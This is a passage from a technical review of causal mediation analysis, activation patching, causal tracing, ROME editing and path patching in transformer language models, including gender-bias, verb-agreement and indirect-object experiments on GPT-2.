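If components act independently, their separate effects should add up to their joint effect. On Winobias, the sum of the heads' separate PIEs differs from their joint PIE by only 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. Vig and colleagues infer that the heads work mostly independently and capture different aspects of gender bias.

For neurons, by contrast, the joint PIE is much larger than the sum of the separate PIEs. In GPT-2 small, the separate PIEs on Professions sum to 4.0, while the joint PIE is 112.3. In the other sizes, the sums range from 2.1 to 6.8 and the joint PIEs from 96.9 to 225.2. Vig and colleagues describe this as synergy, meaning that the neurons amplify each other's effects.

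The choice of scale may explain much of this contrast. Suppose two groups of components independently add fixed amounts to the logit difference. Each group then multiplies the ratio by a fixed factor. If their separate effects are 0.20 and 0.04, the joint effect is 1.20 × 1.04 − 1 = 0.248, close to the sum of 0.24. If their separate effects are 10 and 9.3, the joint effect is 11 × 10.3 − 1 = 112.3, far above the sum of 19.3.

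The heads' effects on Winobias are small enough that adding and multiplying them give almost the same answer, but the joint effect of the neurons on Professions is far too large for that. A large gap between the neurons' joint effect and the sum of their individual effects could therefore appear even if no neuron affected what another contributes to the logit difference. The head and neuron experiments also used different datasets and edits, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that neurons cooperate and heads do not.

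The effects of neurons in different layers also overlap. When the researchers plotted the effects in the distilled model, they saw vertical stripes, because when a neuron had a strong effect, the neuron at the same index in the next layer often did too. This happens because each layer adds to the entries it receives from the residual stream and passes them on. Summing effects over layers may therefore count the same signal several times.

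### Why direct and indirect effects nearly add up

For each of the top heads in GPT-2 small, the direct and indirect effects approximately add up to the total effect. The same is true when all heads together form the mediator. In every model except the distilled one, the joint indirect effect of the heads is larger than the direct effect, so most of the influence of the pronoun swap on Winobias passes through the attention weights. Some of the rest may come directly from the pronoun, because "he" could make "was caring" less likely regardless of which professions the sentence mentions.

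Vig and colleagues found this additivity surprising in such a nonlinear model, and worked out a condition that guarantees it:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

The left side is the mediator's TIE and the right side is its PIE, both measured as plain differences. The condition therefore requires the interaction to be zero, in which case the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Dividing by Y(0, M(0)) and averaging over prompts do not change this.

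To test the condition, Vig et al. computed both sides for every head and every Winobias example, and fitted a straight line. The slope was 1.04 and the intercept 0.00, so the two sides agree well on average. But R² was 0.78, so they agree less closely for individual heads and prompts.

The size of the effects helps here too. If a head and the rest of the model make independent contributions to the logit difference, then for each prompt

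1 + total effect = (1 + direct effect) × (1 + indirect effect),

and the interaction is the product of the direct and indirect effects. With effects of 0.20 and 0.04, this is only 0.008. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, likewise trace the small interactions to the small edit, a single pronoun, though on a gender-bias task in GPT-2 small they find a rank correlation of only 0.603 between the heads' PIEs and TIEs.

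The decomposition holds trivially for the set of all neurons. Setting every neuron to its value from the edited prompt reproduces the edited run, so the indirect effect equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero.

### How far the results depend on the setup

Effects under the ratio metric have no upper limit but cannot fall below −1, so a few prompts with extreme ratios can dominate an average. In GPT-2 small, for example, the average total effect is 129.4 for stereotypically female professions and 15.2 for stereotypically male ones.

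Vig and colleagues repeated several analyses with three other metrics, including the difference between the two candidates' probabilities after rescaling them to sum to 1. The same broad patterns appeared, and larger models generally still had larger effects, but the size of the increase depended on the metric. On the filtered Winobias prompts, the effect in XL is 8.9 times that in the distilled model with the ratio, 4.6 times with the rescaled difference, and 1.3 times with total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. These checks cover total effects and maps of indirect effects, but not the comparison between separate and joint neuron effects, where the metric's scale matters most.

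The ratio also needs exactly two candidates. To include a gender-neutral option, Vig et al. replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". Total effects were much smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 in the reported models, and the important neurons were spread more evenly across the layers. Of the 100 neurons with the largest effects in GPT-2 small, only about 30 were in the embedding and first layer. Vig et al. take this as a sign that the embeddings lack gender-neutral information. But the experiment could not distinguish the singular "they" from the plural "they" in sentences like "The accountant said that they [the people] need to pay taxes".

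One NeurIPS reviewer (2020) asked what the intervention would be if a neuron might encode any of 20 topics. Another pointed out that the templates test only the profession noun, although verbs such as "cry" can also carry gender associations. This reviewer also doubted that effects would still be concentrated in a few components for more complex sentences.

A third reviewer asked whether the findings could help build better models. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) partly answers this. It applied mediation analysis and two other methods to GPT-2 small, which selected overlapping sets of components. Fine-tuning only those components reduced gender bias, with less damage to general language modelling than fine-tuning the whole model. However, the components selected varied with the dataset.

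Vig and colleagues found only some of the GPT-2 results in other kinds of model. In Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also generate text one token at a time, a few heads again dominate, and the direct and indirect effects roughly add up to the total effect. But none of the other models showed GPT-2's pattern for neurons, a strong effect in the embedding followed by a rapid drop.

Masked models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, were harder to test. They predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so they don't directly provide a probability for the next word. The researchers tried six ways to score a phrase such as "was caring". In BERT-large, the total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 depending on the method, and the indirect effects looked concentrated in a few heads under one method but not under another.

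They also report that larger versions of a model tend to have larger total effects. This holds for the masked models on Winobias, with one exception among the scoring methods. On Professions the trend reverses, with a total effect of 29.6 in RoBERTa-base and 1.8 in RoBERTa-large, so it is less general than it appears from the GPT-2 results.

### The follow-up on subject-verb agreement

Verb agreement suits a two-way outcome better, because the verb is either singular or plural. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to verb agreement. Their outcome is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. Their edit, swap-number, switches the subject between singular and plural, so the form that was wrong becomes right. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures.

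When the verb directly follows its subject, total effects in GPT-2 range from 1,000 to 5,000. The effect for a pair of prompts, plus 1, equals the odds in favour of the correct verb after the singular subject times the odds after the plural subject. If the two odds are equal, an effect of 1,000 means odds of about 32 to 1 for each subject. A strong preference is correct for verb agreement, whereas in the gender bias tests the model would ideally have no preference between the pronouns.

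Larger models did not have consistently larger effects. Adverbs between subject and verb increased the effect, perhaps because they signal that a verb is coming, while a phrase containing another noun, as in "The mother behind the cars approves", reduced it.

Finlayson and colleagues then measured the neurons' PIEs and found two patterns in GPT-2 and Transformer-XL. When subject and verb are adjacent, the effects of the top neurons keep growing towards the last layer. When even one word separates them, the effects peak at the embedding and again in the upper-middle layers, then fall to zero by the last layer. They interpret these patterns as two separate mechanisms for agreement. XLNet shows the second pattern for all structures, which they attribute to its training on many word orders.

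The two patterns may have a simpler explanation. If the intervention is at the edited word, as in the gender experiments, then in the adjacent case it changes the last position, from which GPT-2 predicts the verb, so a change in the final layer can affect the scores directly. In the separated case, the subject's neurons can affect the verb only if a later layer moves their information to the last position. No layer follows the final one, so the subject's final-layer neurons must have zero effect whatever mechanism the model uses. XLNet also fits this explanation, because it predicts the missing word from a separate stream of vectors at that word's position, even when the subject comes immediately before it. The two patterns are therefore not enough to establish two mechanisms.

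Finlayson and colleagues also compared syntactic structures by counting how many of each layer's top 5% of neurons two structures had in common. In layer 21 of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, the overlap broadly followed a measure of syntactic similarity that they had built from features such as the distance between subject and verb. The match was less close in the other layers.

Attention heads gave no clear result. In GPT-2 small, the heads' indirect effects were positive about as often as negative for most structures, and their sum was close to zero, so Finlayson and colleagues suspected noise. They got more consistent results when they set each head's attention to zero. With this method, one head in the lowest layer mattered for every structure, but it always attended to the second word of the prompt, whatever that word's grammatical role.

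The choice of mediator could explain why swapping the subject's number had so little effect. A head may attend equally strongly to "key" and "keys" but pass on different information for each. Replacing its attention weights would then have no effect, while replacing its output could change the verb. Later experiments that patched head outputs found heads with clear effects on agreement, such as the one in layer 13 of a Gemma model. Even so, according to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), few causal studies have examined how far different constructions share attention heads.

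## When a causal effect is identifiable in a neural network

Measuring natural effects directly requires testing the same people twice, once treated and once untreated. Pearl noted that this is rarely feasible, but with a language model it takes seconds. Vig et al. build their method on this difference, treating each prompt as one unit, like a patient in a trial. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called the inability to observe one unit under two different treatments the "fundamental problem of causal inference." Vig et al. argue that a trained network doesn't have this problem, because researchers can produce its output for the same prompt under any intervention.

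Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, describe a two-step experiment that would reveal the mixed outcome Y(1, M(0)) for one person, if it were possible to start again with the same person. Activation patching carries out exactly this experiment. For the attention head in the example with "key" and "keys", it takes two runs:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and store the head's output, M(0).
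2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" with the head's output set to M(0), and record the logit difference, Y(1, M(0)).

The first run has no influence on the second, because the weights stay the same and the model keeps no memory between runs. The researcher computes the nested counterfactual instead of inferring it. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022) does the same with any causal model that it can simulate, by evaluating the mediator under one treatment and then the outcome under the other. Without such a model, an analyst first has to rewrite the nested expression in simpler terms.

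In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe the situation in neural networks as almost the opposite of that in most causal analysis. Researchers know the causal model down to its individual parameters, but there are an enormous number of parameters, and most have no obvious meaning.

### Confounding and cross-world assumptions

In a study of patients, an unmeasured trait may influence both the mediator and the outcome. For example, people who take aspirin may recover more often because they also look after themselves better. Networks have many such common causes, since the prompt influences every activation and an early head can influence both a later head and the output. But when a researcher sets the later head's output, the early head no longer determines it. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the network contains no extra randomness,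 so the prompt and the intervention determine all the other activations and the output.

In studies of people, cross-world independence can also fail without anyone noticing. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser give an example in which the "treatment" is enrolment in a trial and the mediator is taking ivermectin, a drug against river blindness. Inside the trial, researchers assign ivermectin at random, and a clinic treats a side effect that can damage the eyes. People outside the trial decide for themselves whether to take ivermectin, and they have no clinic.

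Some people are more inclined than others to accept medical care. Outside the trial, this inclination affects who takes ivermectin but has no other effect on eyesight. Inside the trial, it affects eyesight through clinic visits but not who gets ivermectin. Because it never affects both in the same setting, an experiment that assigns enrolment and ivermectin shows no confounding. But the pure direct effect combines the ivermectin people would choose outside the trial with the eyesight they would have inside it. The inclination affects both of these, so Pearl's formula can give the wrong answer.

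Similar links are likely in language models. For instance, a long phrase between subject and verb may influence both a head's output on one version of the prompt and the verb scores on the other. Researchers don't need to assume that such links are absent, because they compute the mixed outcome for each pair of prompts before averaging, so the individual results include the effect of any link. If we could rerun patients in this way, we could also tell apart the two made-up populations from the drug example.

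### Two values for one residual stream

Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that every mediator in a transformer has a recanting witness, a variable that must take different values along different paths. This witness is the residual stream, which feeds each component and also carries the same information past it. For an attention head, the other heads in its layer also carry this information past it.

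```
                   ┌──> head ───┐
residual stream ───┤            ├──> later layers ──> scores
                   └── bypass ──┘
```

To compute the head's PIE, the head must receive the stream from the "key" prompt while the bypass carries the stream from the "keys" prompt. The researcher runs both prompts and combines the recorded values. With the invented numbers from the earlier example, the four combinations are:

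| Bypass from | Head's output from | Experiment | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keys" | "keys" | Counterfactual run | −2.0 |
| "keys" | "key" | Denoising | −0.5 |
| "key" | "keys" | Noising | +2.5 |
| "key" | "key" | Clean run | +3.0 |

The method extends to single connections because the residual stream is a sum. To change only what head B receives from head A, the researcher subtracts A's contribution from B's input and adds the contribution A made in the other run. All other components still receive A's original contribution. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a general definition in which every connection outside the chosen paths carries its value from the reference run. Researchers can therefore compute path-specific effects in a transformer that Avin and colleagues proved unidentifiable from experiments on patients.

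### Why observation alone is not enough

A researcher who only records activations and outputs cannot compute these effects in the same way. Observational studies compare treated and untreated people who are alike in all other relevant respects, so each group of similar people must include both. Statisticians call this requirement positivity, which Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) define in *Positivity* as a non-zero probability of an action for every combination of confounding variables that occurs in the population.

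In a language model, the prompt is a common cause of a head's activation and the output. To isolate the head's effect without intervening, we would need to compare runs with the same prompt but different activations. No such runs exist, because the prompt determines the activation. Comparing different prompts doesn't solve the problem, since activations in the rest of the network change too.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a related result about learned features. To illustrate, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, p and q, and on every recorded prompt q is 0 and the output equals p. The later layers might compute p or p + 5q. Both formulas fit all the recordings, but adding 1 to q leaves the output unchanged under the first and raises it by 5 under the second.

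The proof generalises this by adding a linear term along a direction in which the recorded activations don't vary. The recordings stay the same, but moving the activation along that direction can now have any effect, positive or negative. This matters in practice because activations have so many dimensions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts with the same task, answer and length in groups of at most 11, so the activations in each group could vary in at most 10 independent directions. When they steered the model by adding a feature's direction to the activation, nearly all of the typical change lay outside the directions they had observed.

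Guo and colleagues give the example of the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. A method that ranks features by how their activity relates to the answer put one feature first and another 23rd. Removing the first barely changed the probability, although it changed the activation four times as much as removing the 23rd, which raised the probability to 0.403. They picked this example after their main analysis, but the broader results are consistent with it. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the model's gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe's accuracy is probably below 50% because it reads only the last position, so it predicts no change when a feature is active only at earlier ones.

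The gradients do better because they come from the weights, which determine how the later layers respond to a change in any direction, including directions in which the activations don't vary across the recorded prompts.

### Access and randomness

Researchers must be able to read and overwrite the activations. Someone who uses a commercial model through an interface that returns only token probabilities can measure the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man", but not how much of that effect passes through a given attention head.

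Computing the scores for the next token is deterministic, but generating text usually involves random sampling. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the random numbers as additional inputs, which makes sampling deterministic. McGrath and colleagues suggest the same for networks with internal noise. We can then ask what the model would have written after an intervention with the same random numbers.

Which token a patched model would sample with the same random numbers depends on how the software turns those numbers into tokens. Suppose a patch changes the probabilities of *is*, *was* and *are* from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 20% and 40%. One method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into stretches of these lengths, in this order, and picks the token whose stretch contains a random draw. A draw of 0.45 gives *is* before the patch and *was* after it. Another method, the Gumbel-max trick, adds a separate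 random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. With this method and the same random numbers, the patch can never change *is* to *was*, because it makes *is* more likely relative to *was*.

Both methods produce the right probabilities before and after the patch, so no number of samples can show which counterfactual text is correct. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) conclude that researchers must specify the sampling mechanism. They choose the Gumbel-max trick, partly because models of human choice have long used the same idea. When they held the noise fixed, they found that interventions on gender also changed unrelated completions.

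*Gumbel Machine* (2026) likewise records the noise and replays it after changing the model's input. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) intervenes on models that reason in vectors instead of words. It avoids randomness where possible and otherwise fixes the random seed. It also uses teacher forcing, which feeds the model a given text instead of the tokens it would have chosen, to isolate how a change spreads.

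If we only want to know how an intervention changes an average, such as how often the model answers correctly, we can sample separately with and without the intervention. The two sets of samples don't need to share noise.

### What the number refers to

Researchers who have access to a network and control its randomness can compute an effect for any edit, mediator and set of prompts. Further conditions must hold for it to be the effect they want to talk about.

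The edit to the prompt should change only the property in question. When Vig and colleagues replace "nurse" with "man", they change the gender but also remove the profession, so the resulting effects are exact for that edit but not purely effects of gender. Comparing "The female nurse" with "The male nurse" would keep the profession and probably the number of tokens, but it would measure how the model responds to a stated gender, not which gender it assumes for a nurse.

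The mediator also has to be a well-defined variable. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser note that interventions on a mediator often have no clear meaning in studies of people. For example, lowering blood pressure with a drug might not have the same effect on the heart as lowering it through diet. In a language model, the output of a particular attention head at the last token position is a definite vector, so setting it has only one meaning. But "the model's representation of grammatical number" is well-defined only once someone specifies which activations in which layer make it up.

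Learned features lie in between. Each is a definite direction, but the set of directions depends on the method that extracted them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger set were missing from a smaller set learned from the same data. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by working with whole layers, but considered layers too coarse to capture everything relevant.

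The patched state must also be a meaningful input to the later layers. Replacing a head's output with its average over many prompts may create an activation that no prompt would produce. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore say that such a patch defines no PIE or interaction effect. Using an activation from a real prompt avoids this problem, but combining it with the rest of another run can still put the model in a state it would never otherwise reach. The change in output is real in both cases, but it may reveal little about how the model normally works.

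Finally, the prompts have to represent the population that the claim is about. Asiaee treats a patching score as an average over two things that researchers should declare: a distribution of prompts and a distribution of interventions. Each single score is exact, so the uncertainty comes only from sampling. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the prompts are independent draws, then with 95% confidence the sample average is within

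√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the true average, where n is the number of prompt pairs. This gives a margin of 0.19 for 50 pairs, while a margin of 0.05 takes 738. The formula is cautious, and Asiaee also offers methods that need fewer runs when the scores vary little. To keep scores in range, Asiaee sets negative ones to 0 and those above 1 to 1, which would hide a head that pushes towards the wrong verb.

An average effect's margin of error applies only to prompts from the specified distribution. A precise average over sentences like "The nurse said that" doesn't establish how the same attention heads behave in a news article.

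### Effects, contributions and circuits

"Identified" can refer to an effect, to a component's contribution or to a circuit, and each requires stronger evidence than the one before. An effect is identified once researchers have fixed the prompts, the intervention and the metric, because they can then compute it. In the example with "key" and "keys", both the PIE of 1.5 and the TIE of 0.5 are identified in this sense.

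We can identify a component's contribution only if the measured effect holds when other parts of the model change. The two figures show that this head's effect depends on the rest of the model. More generally, Kadu and colleagues show that patching components one at a time can fail to reveal such dependence. Suppose head A feeds head B and we can summarise their outputs by single numbers, a and b. Both numbers are 0 on the clean prompt, and B normally copies A. One candidate mechanism computes a + b, and another computes a + b + 5a(b − a).

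| Intervention | a | b | a + b | a + b + 5a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A and let B respond | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A and hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |

Patching only A or only B cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, because the extra term is zero whenever a = 0 or b = a. Patching B alone raises the output by 1 under both. But once A has changed, moving B from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 under the first mechanism and by 6 under the second.

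Kadu and colleagues calculate what single patches leave untested if all connections are linear and the candidate mechanisms are polynomials of degree up to three. Patching one component at a time leaves 30% of the dimensions of the space of candidate mechanisms untested with two components, and 71.4% with five. In 185 experiments on three trained models, whose connections are not exactly linear, every difference in this class had some effect under single patches. But in 171 of them, the mean-square effect of an interaction like the one above was more than ten times as large when the researchers patched both components together.

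This limit comes from the choice of experiments, since anyone with access to the model can also run the missing patches. Kadu and colleagues ran them for two connected heads in GPT-2 small that help the model complete a sentence with the right name. They changed the upstream head, then compared the model's output when the downstream head had its clean value with the output when it had a replacement value. In the median run, the downstream head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, so here the effect measured before the upstream change was still about right after it. They call the result exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

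A circuit is identifiable only if the evidence rules out other circuits that would produce the same measurements. Lin and Liu argue that this requires assumptions that papers should state explicitly. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components account for all the causal routes, the patch does not activate a route that is normally dormant, and the metric reflects the behaviour of interest. The first can fail even when every measurement is exact. If two heads write the same vector and later layers need only one of them, a circuit containing either head reproduces the behaviour equally well.

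## From ranked components to circuits

The method of Vig and colleagues ranks heads or neurons by effect. Mueller and colleagues stress that finding influential components is not enough to understand a mechanism. A ranking doesn't show how the components are connected. Two heads may both have large effects because one feeds the other, or because they work in parallel. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers learned to measure effects along chosen connections, and mapped the connections GPT-2 small uses to complete one kind of sentence. Research on factual recall shortly before this scored one location at a time, but also included an experiment on paths.

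### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city in which the Space Needle stands. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that uses random noise instead of a counterfactual prompt. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers store the residual stream at every layer and position.
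2. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they use the same noise but set the residual stream at one layer and one position back to its clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

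The indirect effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. This is a PIE, with the noised prompt as the reference.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, using ten noise samples per fact. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a reported total effect of 18.6 percentage points. States with large indirect effects cluster in two places. One is the last few layers at the last position, which is unsurprising because the model computes its scores from the final state there. The other, a new discovery, is the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15 of 48, recovers 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect.

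The residual stream is a running total, so restoring it doesn't reveal which components wrote the important information. Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring one layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect of the MLP layers peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Because these effects come from blocks of ten layers, they can't show that the model keeps a fact in one particular MLP layer.

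They then tested which paths carried the effect. They restored the state at the last subject token in one layer but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The restored information could therefore reach the answer only by routes that avoid those MLP layers. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such contrast. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers look up properties of the subject once the model has processed its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the last position. The average pattern has exceptions. When the model predicts who makes Windows Media Player, for instance, the decisive token is "Windows".

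Researchers who corrupt inputs with noise don't need to write a matching second prompt, but a noised embedding doesn't correspond to any word. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, compare the two methods on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 small usually completes with another number. When they corrupted the input to head 6 in layer 5 with noise, the probability of a numerical completion fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they instead used the input from a prompt with a different number, the probability was 88.0%. They suspect that this head helps the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, which is still clear when the number changes but is obscured by noise.

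### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing the model's weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory. The neuron activations at the subject's last token are the key k, and the layer's output is the value v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces W with

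W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. The formula uses the matrix C, which summarises the keys the layer receives on ordinary text, to disturb other memories as little as possible. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL at the last subject token, the edits carried over best to rephrased prompts around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects peaked. They took this agreement as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

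That comparison uses averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether its result holds for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J knows. For each fact and layer, they measured what share of the lost probability they could recover by restoring the MLP outputs around that layer. They also edited the fact at that layer and measured how much the new answer's probability rose, as a share of the possible increase. Across facts, the correlation between the two measures was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero at most other layers.

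| Predictor of ROME's success | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its edits achieved more than 96% of the possible increase at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found much the same with other ways of scoring an edit, and with four editing methods applied to five goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship between tracing effect and edit success was strongest when the goal was to make the model give the correct answer to a noised prompt, which imitates the tracing experiment.

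They attribute this to information accumulating over many layers, which lets an edit in one layer override what others have contributed. Tracing measures which states carry the fact during a run, while an edit tests where changing the weights can alter the answer. On this reading, the tracing effects are still correct, but a successful edit no longer confirms them. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which editing one well-chosen attention head made a model as truthful as fine-tuning all of its weights did. The paper finds that this result does not support the claim that truthfulness is localised.

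Even the agreement between averages varies from model to model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the average tracing effect and editing success have a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation is only 0.33, because edits still work in layers where the tracing effect has declined.

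### Patching a single connection

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component at once. Testing whether head A feeds head B requires changing only what B receives from A. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to do this.

A head derives three inputs from the residual stream, which are its queries, keys and values. It computes its attention weights by comparing the query from the current position with the key from each available position, then uses these weights to average the values from those positions. In path patching, the sender is the component whose output changes. The receiver is either the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its scores.

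The procedure uses an original prompt, a new prompt and four forward passes:

| Pass | Prompt | What the researchers overwrite | What the model recomputes | What they store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | New | Nothing | Everything | The sender's output |
| B | Original | Nothing | Everything | All heads' outputs and the logit difference |
| C | Original | The sender gets its value from A, and all other heads keep their values from B | MLP layers and normalisation | The receiver's input |
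| D | Original | The receiver's input gets its value from C | Everything else | The logit difference |

Freezing the other heads in pass C prevents the change from reaching the receiver through them. In pass D, the sender returns to its original output, so only the receiver's input reflects the change. Everything after the receiver can still respond to it. The effect of the connection is the change in the logit difference between passes B and D. If the receiver is the final state, this is the sender's direct effect on the scores.

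Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers respond, so "direct" here means only that no other attention head lies in between. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that leaves the other components unfrozen, so its scores include influence that reaches the receiver through intermediate heads. The paper notes that these scores don't establish direct communication between two heads.

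Path patching computes Pearl's path-specific effect for the paths that run from the sender to the receiver and onward. It is a noising measure because the rest of the model processes the original prompt.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. They explain it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, which both add to a residual stream:

A = x + f₀(x), and output = A + f₁(A).

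The input x reaches the output along four paths. Giving each path its own copy of x turns the formula into

output = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃)).

To patch one path, we change only its copy of x. For example, suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, and x is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. The original output is 1 + 2 + 3² = 12. Setting x₃ to 0 changes only what the second layer receives from the first, and the output falls by 8, to 1 + 2 + 1² = 4. Setting x₁ to 0 changes only the first layer's direct contribution, and the output falls by 2. Ordinary patching of the first layer changes both and lowers the output by 10. Path patching splits this effect into 8 through the second layer and 2 directly. The two effects add up to the total because the paths meet only in the final sum. In a deeper network, the paths could also meet inside another nonlinear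 layer, and then their separate effects might not add up to the total.

### The indirect object task

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 small works out which of two people receives something, a task they call indirect object identification (IOI). For example, given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

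The prompts came from 15 templates, filled in with names from a list of 100 English first names that are each a single token. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit of the indirect object exceeded that of the subject by 3.56 on average. The indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts, and the model gave it an average probability of 49%.

Wang and colleagues' counterfactual prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". These ABC prompts keep the grammar but have no repeated name, and so no single correct answer. Swapping "Mary" and "John" would have changed the answer but left a repeated name in the sentence, which would have hidden any head whose output indicates only that some name occurs twice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found that one of the four heads that Wang and colleagues call induction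 heads has the second-largest noising effect in the model with ABC prompts, whereas none of the four would be in the top 26 with swapped names.

### Working backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues began their search at the model's output, taking each head in turn as the sender and the final state at the last position as the receiver. They write head 6 in layer 9 as 9.6, counting both from 0. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, so these heads normally help the model. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two normally push towards the wrong name.

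Path patching identifies a connection but not its function, so the researchers followed each search with experiments on the heads they had found. The three helpful heads direct 59% of their attention to the indirect object on average. To test whether these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers simulated full attention to a name and checked whether it was among the five tokens whose scores the head raised most. The name was among them in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so the researchers called these heads name movers. The two harmful heads also attend to names but lower their scores, so the researchers called them negative name movers.

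To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", Wang and colleagues used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four important senders in layers 7 and 8. These senders are called the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

To find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, the researchers patched in their outputs from altered sentences. They separated two signals: which name to avoid (the token signal) and which position to avoid (the position signal). Let T be 1 if the token signal is correct, 0 if it refers to an unrelated name and −1 if it points to the wrong name, and let P be 1 or −1 for a correct or reversed position signal. The logit difference is then approximately

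2.31P + 0.99T,

with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. With both signals reversed, the measured value is −3.16, so the model prefers "John" about as strongly as it preferred "Mary" before. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses these two signals as variables in its reference model of the task and tests how well they can be matched to subsets of the four heads.

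One step further back, Wang and colleagues found heads that feed the values of the S-inhibition heads at the second "John". Two of them attend from there to the first "John", and two attend to "went", the word after it. The second pair are induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. Induction heads continue repeated text. If A was followed by B earlier, then after another A they attend to B and raise its score. To find B, they rely on earlier heads that record at each position which token came before it. Wang and colleagues found two such heads by path patching to the keys of the induction heads at "went".

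Both pairs seem to supply the position signal. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Using sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

The last group came from a test for omissions. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Repeating the first search in this damaged model revealed heads that now did much of the copying. These backup name movers have little effect while the name movers are working, so a ranking of single heads would have placed most of them low. The complete circuit has 26 heads:

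| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
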